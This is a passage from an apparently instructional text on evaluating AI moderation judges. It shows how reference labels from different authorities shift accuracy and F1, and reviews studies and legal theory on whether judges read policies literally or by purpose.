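In the last example, the two judges swapped places in the accuracy ranking when the developer ruled on leaflets, though neither changed a verdict. The same can happen whenever two authorities label one golden set. How far a judge's accuracy moves depends on how many items the authorities label differently and whose labels the judge matches on those items.

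### The limit on the gap

Suppose authorities A and B give every item in the golden set a yes/no label and differ on a share d of the items. On the rest, the judge matches both authorities or neither. Let u be the share of the whole golden set on which the judge matches both. This share counts equally toward the judge's accuracy against A and its accuracy against B.

On a disputed item, one authority has answered "violation" and the other "no violation", so the judge must match exactly one of them. If it sides with A on a share q of the disputed items, it sides with B on a share 1 − q. Therefore:

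- accuracy under A = u + dq
- accuracy under B = u + d(1 − q)
- accuracy under A minus accuracy under B = d(2q − 1)

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed d in either direction. If the dosage clause's author and a crowd disagree on 10 per cent of the replies, switching from one authority to the other can raise or lower a judge's accuracy by at most 10 points. The change reaches 10 points only if the judge agrees with the same authority on every disputed reply.

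A small gap doesn't show that the authorities agree. If the judge matches each of them on half of the disputed items, the gap is zero whatever d is. For example, a judge might match the author on every leaflet and the crowd on every translation, and the differences would cancel out in the totals.

If two authorities give different yes-or-no labels on a share d of conversations, a judge matches exactly one of them on each of those. If it matches both on a share u, its two accuracies add up to 2u + d. Since u can't be more than 1 − d, their average can't be more than 1 − d/2. The safety experts and the crowd in the DICES data differed on 34 per cent of conversations, so no judge could score above 83 per cent against both.

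All this assumes two possible verdicts. If the judge must also name the type of violation, it can disagree with both authorities on a disputed item. The accuracy gap is then d multiplied by the difference between the share of disputed items on which the judge matches A and the share on which it matches B, so it is still no larger than d.

### A reversal on 1,000 items

Suppose a policy's author and a crowd label 1,000 items and dispute 100 of them. A company tests two judges on the full set.

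| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed items matched, out of 900 | 860 | 870 |
| Disputed items on which it sides with the author | 80 | 30 |
| Disputed items on which it sides with the crowd | 20 | 70 |
| Accuracy by the author's labels | 94% | 90% |
| Accuracy by the crowd's labels | 88% | 94% |

The company would choose Judge X if it used the author's labels and Judge Y if it used the crowd's. Judge Y gets more items right where the author and the crowd agree, which adds one percentage point to its overall accuracy relative to Judge X. Where they disagree, Judge X matches the author on 50 more items than Judge Y does, a difference of five points. Those five points count for Judge X under the author's labels, so it leads by four, and against it under the crowd's, so it trails by six.

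More generally, two judges swap places if d times the difference in their q is larger than the difference in their u. Here the first quantity is 0.1 × 0.5, or five points, and the second is one point. If the author and the crowd had disagreed on only 10 items, with each judge's match percentages unchanged, Judge Y would have scored higher under both sets of labels.

The company therefore needs enough disputed items to estimate q. With 100 of them, Judge X's 80 per cent is accurate to within about 8 points. With only ten, an uneven split could easily be chance, as it could among the ten crowd workers who labelled the dosage reply.

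### How often two authorities disagree

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, gives a value of d for an expert and a crowd. Crowd annotators labelled 1,200 items as anti-immigrant or not, and an independent expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert differed from the crowd majority on 14 of the 120, so d is 11.7 per cent. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 per cent.

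The expert and the crowd disagreed on 14 items, even though their totals were close, with the expert calling 36 items anti-immigrant and the crowd 38. The crowd must have flagged eight items that the expert passed, and passed six that the expert flagged. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about d by comparing how often two authorities find violations.

A language model's labels matched the expert's on 91 of the 120 items, or 75.8 per cent. The identity implies that the same labels are between 64 and 87.5 per cent accurate against the crowd majority on those items.

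The crowd had split on 11 of the 14 disputed items. It split on 39 items in all, so an evaluator who had kept the individual votes could have found most of the disputes by showing the expert only those items, a third of the sample. This would have missed the three items that the crowd labelled unanimously and the expert labelled the other way. Those three may be the most interesting, because an evaluator couldn't tell from the votes that they are open to dispute.

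*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares language models with three human authorities on posts from the social network Bluesky: the platform's own moderation service and two of the paper's authors. Pairs of human authorities agreed on whether a post was rude for 83 to 92 per cent of posts. The models agreed with the platform on 84 to 91 per cent, and GPT-5 on 85 per cent. Replacing one human authority with another could therefore change a model's accuracy by up to 17 points for the pair that agreed least, and up to 8 for the pair that agreed most. The best and worst models were 7 points apart, so the choice of authority could matter as much as the choice of model.

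The paper also scores the models on posts that all three human authorities labelled the same way. On these posts d is zero, so a model gets the same score against every authority, which makes them a good place to look for plain misreadings.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* also found that labels decided by a majority of three Pinterest reviewers differ from labels decided by one. The same company's reviewers can therefore supply two different authorities, so an evaluator who reports "agreement with human reviewers" should say how many reviewers decided each label.

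### Bluesky's labels and the researchers' labels

A larger comparison comes from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They built ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that have both the platform's labels and their own. It consists of four groups of 1,000:

- random posts
- moderated posts, to which Bluesky had applied one of nine labels, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat"
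- near-moderated posts, which closely resemble the moderated ones in content but have no label from Bluesky
- safe posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently. They began with a pilot of 100 posts, which they used to write a codebook with rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.813, and most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. A third researcher settled the disagreements that the two could not resolve through discussion.

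The researchers then gave several AI models Bluesky's label definitions, its community guidelines and more detailed rules, and scored the models against the researchers' own labels. The paper reports each model's precision and recall, which can be combined with the share of posts that the researchers called violations to calculate accuracy under both authorities. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.5. Every figure in it except the first two shares of disputed posts is calculated from rounded numbers and could be off by about a point.

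| Posts | Disputed by researchers and platform | Disputed posts on which Gemini sides with researchers | Accuracy by researchers' labels | Accuracy by platform's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 87% | 88% | 62% |
| Moderated | 16.3% | about a third | 86% | 92% |
| Random | about 2% | 62 to 76% | 98% | 97% |

The platform had labelled none of the near-moderated posts, so every post Gemini flagged counts as an error against the platform's labels. The researchers considered 34.6 per cent of these posts violations, and Gemini flagged 87 per cent of those violations. By the identity, the gap between Gemini's accuracy against the researchers' labels and its accuracy against the platform's is 0.346 × (2 × 0.87 − 1), or about 26 points.

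On the moderated posts the gap is reversed, and Gemini scores higher against Bluesky's labels than against the researchers'. Bluesky had labelled all 1,000 of these posts, and the researchers disagreed with it on 16.3 per cent of them. Gemini's verdicts usually matched Bluesky's on the disputed posts. The choice of labels can therefore make Gemini look better or worse without any change in its verdicts.

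The mix of posts matters as much as the authority. Developers often fill a golden set with difficult cases because easy ones hardly distinguish between judges. This raises d, so accuracy will move much more when the authority changes than it would on ordinary traffic.

### What a missing platform label means

Only part of the 26-point gap comes from Bluesky and the researchers reading the policy differently. Bluesky's moderators may have examined an unlabeled post and accepted it, or nobody may have examined it. Near-moderated posts are especially likely to include oversights, because Majumdar and colleagues chose them as candidates for violations the platform had missed.

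Bluesky can apply six of the nine labels without anyone there considering the post. Software gives each image a set of scores, and Bluesky applies a label if a score passes a fixed threshold. The threshold for "self-harm" is 0.96. An image that scores 0.95 goes unlabelled, but that doesn't mean anyone at Bluesky decided that the self-harm rule didn't cover it.

Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so those decisions are better evidence of how Bluesky interprets its policy. But the company has not published the rules its moderators follow. The researchers worked from the public definitions and their own codebook, and judged each post without the surrounding conversation. A moderator who saw a reply in its thread could therefore have recognised an insult in a post the researchers called harmless, even if both read the relevant clause the same way.

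Bluesky could measure how much of the gap comes from differences in interpretation by mixing the near-moderated posts into its moderators' ordinary queue. The researchers found about 346 violations among these posts. If the moderators reviewed the posts, agreed about 250 of the violations and flagged nothing else, 96 disputed posts would remain and the gap could be no larger than 9.6 points.

The researchers' labels are also an imperfect authority. None of the labellers was an expert moderator, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. Their kappa of 0.813 covers all 4,000 posts, including 1,000 safe ones on which the two labellers never disagreed. Agreement was much lower on harder material. Two of the researchers also reviewed moderated posts that two of the AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labelled differently, and said whether they preferred one decision, both or neither. Their kappa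 was only 0.27. Where one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two reviewers agreed on the better decision in 40 per cent of cases, so a single reference label for such a post would often hide a disagreement between them.

### Learning from the platform's decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the written rules with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. One might expect this to bring a model closer to the platform's reading. With Gemma 4 it did so on the moderated posts, where accuracy by the platform's labels rose from about 93 to 96 per cent. On the near-moderated posts it fell from about 59 to 52 per cent. By the researchers' labels, accuracy changed by only about a point in either group. (These figures again come from arithmetic on the published table.)

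The choice of examples probably explains the result. The model saw ten posts for each label that Bluesky had applied, plus ten safe posts from the organisations' accounts. It could learn what the platform flags, but it saw no borderline posts that the platform had left unlabelled. A company that wants a judge to learn its moderators' reading from examples should include some crude or suggestive posts that the moderators reviewed and allowed.

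### F1 when violations are rare

The researchers labelled only 2.7 per cent of the random posts as violations. Across all the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and Bluesky's moderation service had 0.22. The paper therefore reports that the best model nearly tripled the platform's score, though their accuracies are almost identical.

The counts behind the scores show how this can happen. The published percentages fit a test on 988 of the 1,000 posts, with 24 violations:

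| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged | Total errors | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 97.9% | 0.60 |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 97.9% | 0.22 |

F1 is twice the number of violations caught, divided by the number of posts flagged plus the number of labelled violations. For Gemini this is 32 / (29 + 24). The formula excludes the roughly 950 harmless posts that Gemini correctly didn't flag. That makes F1 useful when violations are rare, but the score depends on only a few dozen posts, so changing a few labels can change it a lot.

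If the researchers had decided that five of Gemini's 13 false alarms were violations, Gemini would have caught 21 of 29 violations, and its F1 would be 42 / (29 + 29), or 0.72. If they had instead decided that five of the 16 violations it caught were harmless, its F1 would be 22 / (29 + 19), or 0.46. Either change would move its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Five changed labels is a modest number compared with the 31 random posts on which the two labellers first disagreed, which is itself more than the 27 they finally counted as violations. They resolved 21 of the disagreements by discussion, and the third researcher decided the other ten. On the near-moderated posts, where violations are common, five similar changes would move Gemini's F1 by less than 0.01.

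The limit of d applies to accuracy but not to F1. On the random posts, the researchers and the platform disagreed on about 2 per cent of the labels, yet switching to the platform's labels could lower Gemini's F1 by 0.4 or more. In the test, the platform had flagged three posts and Gemini flagged 29. Even if Gemini had caught all three, its F1 by the platform's labels would be 6 / (29 + 3), or 0.19.

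Chance also affects the scores. Gemini's recall of 16 out of 24 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 47 to 82 per cent. A larger random sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't settle whether the researchers or the platform had the right labels. A report on rare violations should therefore give the counts as well as F1, so that readers can work out how much a few different labels would change the score.

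### Raters who would accept either verdict

So far each authority has given one label per item. But a rater may think both verdicts on the leaflet reply are reasonable and choose one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects a judge's score by comparing forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where she marks every answer she considers reasonable.

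Suppose 100 raters label the leaflet reply under forced choice, and 40 choose "violation" and 60 choose "no violation". If 18 of those 60 would also have accepted "violation", then 58 of the 100 raters consider it a reasonable verdict. If the company wants to block any reply for which at least half of its raters consider "violation" reasonable, it should block this one, even though most raters chose "no violation".

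Guerdan and colleagues use β for the share of raters rejecting the positive answer under forced choice who would still include it in their response set. In the example, β is 18 / 60, or 0.3. If a share v of raters votes "violation" under forced choice, then v + β(1 − v) of them consider that verdict reasonable. With β at 0.3, that share passes 50 per cent once v reaches about 29 per cent. The two methods therefore give different labels to every reply that between 29 and 50 per cent of raters call a violation under forced choice. The two questions act like two authorities, with those replies as the disputed items, even though the raters and their views are the same.

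An evaluator can't recover β from the forced votes. The totals would be the same whether the 60 raters who answered "no violation" had all ruled out the other verdict or had all found it a close call. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the underlying response sets only if the task tells raters what to do when more than one answer fits. A "maybe" option with clear instructions would meet this condition.

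AI judges also differ in how they make forced choices. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Two judges could therefore find the same answers reasonable and still receive different scores, if only one of them tends to resolve close calls as the human raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They chose the best judge by each of several measures of agreement, then checked how well it did a job such as filtering content. In the conference version, which covers nine commercial models, the judge chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one chosen with response sets. In a version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the toxicity task under forced choice, but its filtering decisions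 were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

These results are at the bad end of the range. On one task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the usual method picked the best judge for estimating how often a property occurs. The models are also old now, so the rankings themselves are of little use.

A more serious limitation is that the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values of β for the human raters, based on the values they had measured for the AI judges. They kept β the same for every item in a task, which seems unrealistic for a content policy. Hardly anybody would accept both verdicts on a reply that doubles a patient's dose, but many might accept both on a leaflet. The experiments show that forced choice can lead a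 company to choose the wrong judge, but how often this happens in practice depends on how real raters fill in response sets.

Finding out would take little extra rating. In the simulations, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to correct the rest of the forced-choice data, and the correction worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. A company could ask its raters to go back over 100 replies and mark every verdict they would accept. It should watch for raters who mark both verdicts just to avoid thinking about a difficult reply.

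With response sets, the company decides what happens to a reply when both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues think it should, because a service for children may want to block every close call and a medical reference service may want to allow them. A golden set could also accept either label on a disputed item. Judge X would then score 96 per cent and Judge Y 97, which compares them fairly on the undisputed items. But the two judges give opposite verdicts on at least 50 of the 100 disputed items, and the company still has to decide which of those to block.

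## Do AI judges follow the letter or the purpose?

When two authorities disagree about an item, one may be reading the clause literally and the other purposively, applying it to serve its author's aim. Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI judges read literally or purposively, partly because the experiments measured different things.

A judge that blocks the leaflet reply may be following the author's wish that doses come from a doctor or pharmacist, or it may flag anything that mentions tablets. The reply therefore can't show how the judge reads the dosage clause. Suppose the assistant instead tells a worried patient to take no more tablets until she has spoken to her pharmacist. The clause's wording seems to forbid this because it is advice about a dose, but the advice refers her to her pharmacist, as the author wanted.

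| How the judge reads the clause | Leaflet reply | "Take no more until you've asked your pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | Allows | Blocks |
| Purposively | Blocks | Allows |
| Broadly, covering anything near the topic | Blocks | Blocks |
| Narrowly, covering only the clearest cases | Allows | Allows |

A test needs both kinds of reply to tell a purposive judge from one that is merely strict.

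### Twelve ways to read a rule

Besides comparing AI constitutions with legislation, He and colleagues tested how AI judges read the rules in those constitutions. They rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as commands, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." They drew 5,000 test items from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Five open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the reply in each conversation complied with a rule.

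The judges worked either without guidance or with one of twelve reading strategies. Two of these, Narrow and Broad, correspond to the legal theories of textualism (interpreting a law by its words) and purposivism (interpreting it by its aim). The other ten come from canons, the rules of thumb lawyers use to interpret texts. Under the canon of negative implication, for example, mentioning one thing suggests that others are excluded, so a clause about prescription medicines leaves out vitamins.

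He and colleagues identified each judge's default reading by taking conversations where the Narrow and Broad instructions led it to opposite verdicts, then checking which verdict it gave without guidance. On average, all five judges leaned towards Broad, some more than others. Broad readings dominated entirely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most judges leaned towards Narrow on a rule against harming or offending any non-Western cultural tradition.

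These results show more about how broadly the judges read rules than about whether they follow a rule's purpose. The judges received each rule as a single sentence with no rationale, so they could only guess at its aim. A broad reading also isn't always stricter, because although reading a ban broadly catches more replies, a judge that reads "support and encourage freedom" broadly may accept more replies as supportive.

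### How far five judges disagree

He and colleagues measure disagreement with Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges says a reply complies, the entropy is −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]. With five judges, this is 0.97 for a three-to-two split, 0.72 for a four-to-one split, and 0 for a unanimous panel. One dissenter produces about three quarters as much entropy as two, so the average over many conversations mostly reflects how often the panel was not unanimous.

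On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 per cent for two rules, one of which required the response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality".

Many of the conversations probably had nothing to do with the rule. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets it, one judge could mark the reply as failing to recognise a right to equality because it never mentions equality, while another could mark it as compliant because nothing in it conflicts with equality. Different reading strategies don't seem to explain the disagreement. When He and colleagues gave the strategies to a single model, Qwen2.5, its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed, and the average entropy never rose above 0.029.

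A rule against medical advice was almost as stable in that test, at 0.043. This is mildly encouraging for the dosage clause, but random conversations rarely involve medicine, so the strategies may have had few cases on which they could differ.

Entropy, like kappa, measures agreement, not correctness. It is zero if all five judges misread the dosage clause in the same way, and rises to 0.72 if one of them reads it correctly.

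### Naming a strategy and rewriting the rule

He and colleagues then took the five rules on which the judges disagreed most and gave all five judges the same strategy. The judges usually disagreed less than they did without guidance, but the benefit depended on the rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with one about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

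They argue that limiting the permitted strategies can't increase entropy in principle, because it leaves fewer readings to choose from. This doesn't follow, because five judges who all agree on a broad reading of the dosage clause by default might disagree about how narrow to be if told to read it narrowly. The prompts that named a strategy also included a warning that many rules contain ambiguities the judges must resolve, which may account for some of the improvement.

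Rewriting the rules also helped. Qwen2.5 judged each conversation under all twelve strategies, and a smaller model edited the rule to make the verdicts more consistent. For the five revised rules, the average entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.10.

In one revision, a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule not to "promote or condone" it. A reply about spreadsheets clearly satisfies the new rule, but it does nothing to discourage torture. The edit may have produced agreement by weakening the rule, although most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches the rulemaker's intent.

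### When principles conflict

Each judge in these experiments applied one rule at a time. When a policy has several principles, a judge can still have a choice to make even if each principle is clear, because one may favour a response that another rules out. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study this latitude in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, using two public datasets where people had chosen the better or safer of two AI responses. They took 21 principles from Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project and had GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured, if either.

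The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither response. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against principles that agree:

| Who chose | Anthropic's dataset | Peking University's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

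GPT-4o's figures are low because the test compares its choices with its own reading of the principles. "Arbitrary" also seems too harsh a word for the human choices. The people making them were not applying these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about harm. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, they were giving opinions rather than applying a rule. The figures do show that DeepSeek's and Claude's preferences matched GPT-4o's reading of the principles more closely than people's preferences did.

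The conflicts show which principles people and models put first. In Anthropic's dataset, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. The three chat models mostly gave most weight to supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles for each annotator and measured the share of pairs that each model put in the opposite order from people. The share was 35 per cent for GPT-4o, 37 per cent for Claude and 53 per cent for DeepSeek. A random ranking would average 50 per cent. On the other dataset, the share was only 16 to 25 per cent.

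These models are old now, but a company still can't assume that an AI judge will weigh its principles the way its staff would. If one clause bans dosage advice and another requires the assistant to explain printed medicine information, reading each one literally won't settle which should take priority.

### Formalist judges in legal experiments

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether GPT-4o decides cases by the rules or is influenced by other considerations. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while the federal judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran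 tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a "formalist judge".

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a follow-up in which the task was to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner didn't think this proved the models were better judges, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. He suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out some of what influences judges.

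AI models may not all decide alike. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. That is a very large gap for one legal question, although the systems were giving advice, not interpreting a rule.

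### Broad and formalist at once

The judges in He and colleagues' study leaned towards broad readings, while GPT-4o looked like a formalist. These findings are compatible because breadth is about how much a rule covers, while formalism is about whether anything besides the rule affects the decision. An AI judge could read "dosage advice" broadly enough to include repeating a leaflet, then apply the rule formalistically by blocking the reply however desperate the patient was. A more lenient judge could read the clause just as broadly but make an exception for a patient stranded far from a pharmacy.

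The studies also make different comparisons. He and colleagues compared each model's default verdicts with its verdicts under two instructions, Broad and Narrow, so "broad" means the defaults were closer to the Broad verdicts than to the Narrow ones. Posner and Saran compared a model with federal judges, so the model could count as formalist simply because the judges gave more weight to sympathy.

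Neither study tests whether a judge follows an author's purpose when it conflicts with her words. An evaluator could test this by giving the judge the dosage clause, a sentence of rationale, and a mix of leaflet replies and "ask your pharmacist" replies. A judge that follows the purpose would block the leaflet replies and allow the referrals. Varying the patient's distress as well would show how formalist the judge is.

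### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Some American lawyers have begun consulting language models about what words ordinarily mean. In one insurance case, a federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. If models were reliable about ordinary meaning, a company could ask one for the literal reading of a clause and use the answer as a reference label.

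*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion about how a legal text applied, and that the models' judgments correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen also reject the idea that models can supply objective evidence of what a legal text means. An AI judge's verdict on the leaflet reply is therefore weak evidence of how patients would understand "dosage advice", and a survey of patients would be better evidence.

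### The words in the post

A judge can also look literal because it reacts to the post's wording rather than the policy's. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models three separate criteria: offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. The wording criterion excluded mild, joking or quoted language unless it was severe, repeated or dominant.

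On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94 per cent of wording-criterion violations, but its accuracy was only 63 per cent. Since it missed so few violations, most of its errors must have been false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often flagged the mild, joking or quoted language that the criterion excluded. These verdicts follow neither the letter nor the purpose of the policy, because its text required the opposite.

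Under the intent criterion, GPT-5.2 caught 33 per cent of the violations in the same comments but 90 per cent of those in OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, so the weakness depends on the material. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed thresholds turned the scores into labels. On OpenAI's dataset, these labels agreed with a simplified version of the original ones on 86 per cent of items for wording and 75 per cent for intent.

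### One policy in several wordings

A verdict that follows from what a clause says should stay the same when the clause is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the actions were safe under a written policy. They changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its force, scope and exceptions.

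AI judges sometimes change a verdict when nothing has changed, so Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times. They subtracted this background rate of changes from the rate after a rewrite:

| Judge | New sentence structure | Equivalent words | Exceptions moved | Background rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
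| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges, while changing the sentence structure affected Gemini most. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than when it was rerun without one. Weng and colleagues tested only one model of that size, so this doesn't show that larger judges in general are unaffected by rewrites.

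Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32 to 71 per cent of the verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges clearly respond to a policy's content. The paper's own figures don't support its conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. Even Gemini changed 35 per cent of its verdicts under the lenient policy, compared with 7.6 per cent above the background rate for the equivalent rewrites as a group. A fairer conclusion is that a single changed verdict doesn't show whether the policy's meaning changed or only its wording.

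Another of their headline figures is that between 18 and 43 per cent of all changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear items, where the human labels were the same under strict and lenient standards. In the main sample behind this analysis, half of the items were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30 per cent of the changes would have been in this group if they had been spread evenly. GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31 per cent, although rewording had no measurable effect on its verdicts. That share suggests that its verdicts were no steadier on clear items than on ambiguous ones, which is a fault, but it isn't evidence that the wording caused the changes.

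The results also depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one. A company therefore has to run the test on its own policy. Neither policy tested here had the hundreds of clauses a large platform might use.

An evaluator could write several equivalent versions of the dosage clause, check with human readers that they mean the same thing, and run the judge a few times on each. If the judge repeatedly allows the leaflet reply when the assistant "must not give" dosage advice but blocks it when the assistant "is prohibited from giving" it, neither verdict should be called the literal reading, because the ordinary meaning of the clause is the same in both versions. Something else about the wording must have made the difference.

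A judge can give consistent verdicts without following the policy's letter, since one that flagged every mention of tablets would also be consistent. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the agent's behaviour "unsafe" in all three runs with the original policy, and switched to "safe" only when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

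## Is a literal verdict wrong when the author meant something else?

An AI judge can follow the ordinary meaning of a clause under every equivalent wording and still return a verdict that the clause's author rejects. Whether that verdict is an error depends partly on how far the wording alone determined the answer before she explained what she meant.

### Clear, ambiguous and silent clauses

Suppose the author meant her dosage clause to block the leaflet reply, because she wanted every dose to come from a doctor or pharmacist. She could have worded the clause in several ways.

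| Wording | What the words settle about the leaflet reply | What her intent adds |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant must not calculate doses of prescription medicines." | They allow it | It contradicts the words |
| "The assistant must not give dosage advice for prescription medicines." | Either verdict is defensible | It favours one of the two readings |
| "The assistant must not diagnose illnesses." | Nothing | It would need a new clause |

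She might have chosen "calculate" because somebody told her that the earlier assistant had miscalculated a dose, when it had really quoted the leaflet for the wrong strength. Copying a number from a leaflet isn't calculating it, so the first clause allows the reply, and a judge can't follow both her words and her intent.

The phrase "dosage advice" is consistent with either verdict. If the prompt includes the author's explanation, the judge has a good reason to block the reply, and blocking it wouldn't contradict anything she wrote.

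The third clause doesn't mention doses. If the rest of the policy doesn't either, a judge that blocks the reply is enforcing a rule that isn't in the policy. Most content policies list what they forbid, so anything that no clause covers is allowed. A policy could instead list the only medical subjects the assistant may discuss. Leaving doses off that list would ban them, but the ban would still come from the policy's wording.

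Only the first wording, therefore, conflicts with what the author meant. Many complaints about literal judges probably concern the second kind of clause, where adding a sentence of explanation to the prompt could change the verdict.

### Hart, Fuller and the truck in the park

This sorting assumes that a reader can tell whether words are clear without first asking what they are for. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about that in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) recount the exchange in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*.

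Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. People may argue about whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars count as vehicles, but the rule plainly bans ordinary cars. Hart thought rules have a core of settled meaning like this, which readers can apply without moral reasoning.

Fuller asked what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, and other citizens who thought it an eyesore invoked the rule against vehicles. The truck is "in perfect working order", so it seems to belong to Hart's core, yet Fuller thought the rule obviously didn't cover it. If the rule is meant to keep visitors safe, a memorial doesn't threaten that purpose the way a moving car does. Fuller thought readers need to know the purpose even to see that the rule bans cars.

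The exchange was part of a larger argument about whether people can identify the law without making moral judgements. Evaluators don't need to settle that argument, but Fuller's example has a close counterpart in the dosage policy. Suppose a pharmacy student asks the assistant to check her homework, which is to work out a dose for an imaginary patient. To check it, the assistant calculates a dose of a prescription medicine, but no real patient will take it.

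The student's case shows that clear words can give a result nobody wants. A literal reader can say that the clause bans the homework and that the company should add an exception for students. Fuller's claim that readers always need the purpose is also stronger than his example supports. Nobody has to think about patient safety to see that "calculate" covers a reply that multiplies a child's weight by a dose per kilogram. He could answer that we consider the purpose too quickly to notice, and more examples are unlikely to settle whether we do. Struchiner and colleagues suggest looking at how people apply rules in practice.

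### How people weigh text and purpose

In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had run around barking. Its stated purpose was to prevent nuisance to customers. Each volunteer considered four cases out of eight, decided whether the customer had broken the rule, and rated several features of the case from 1 to 7. These are five of the cases:

| Case | Said the rule was broken | "Was a dog" | "Bothered other customers" |
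|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

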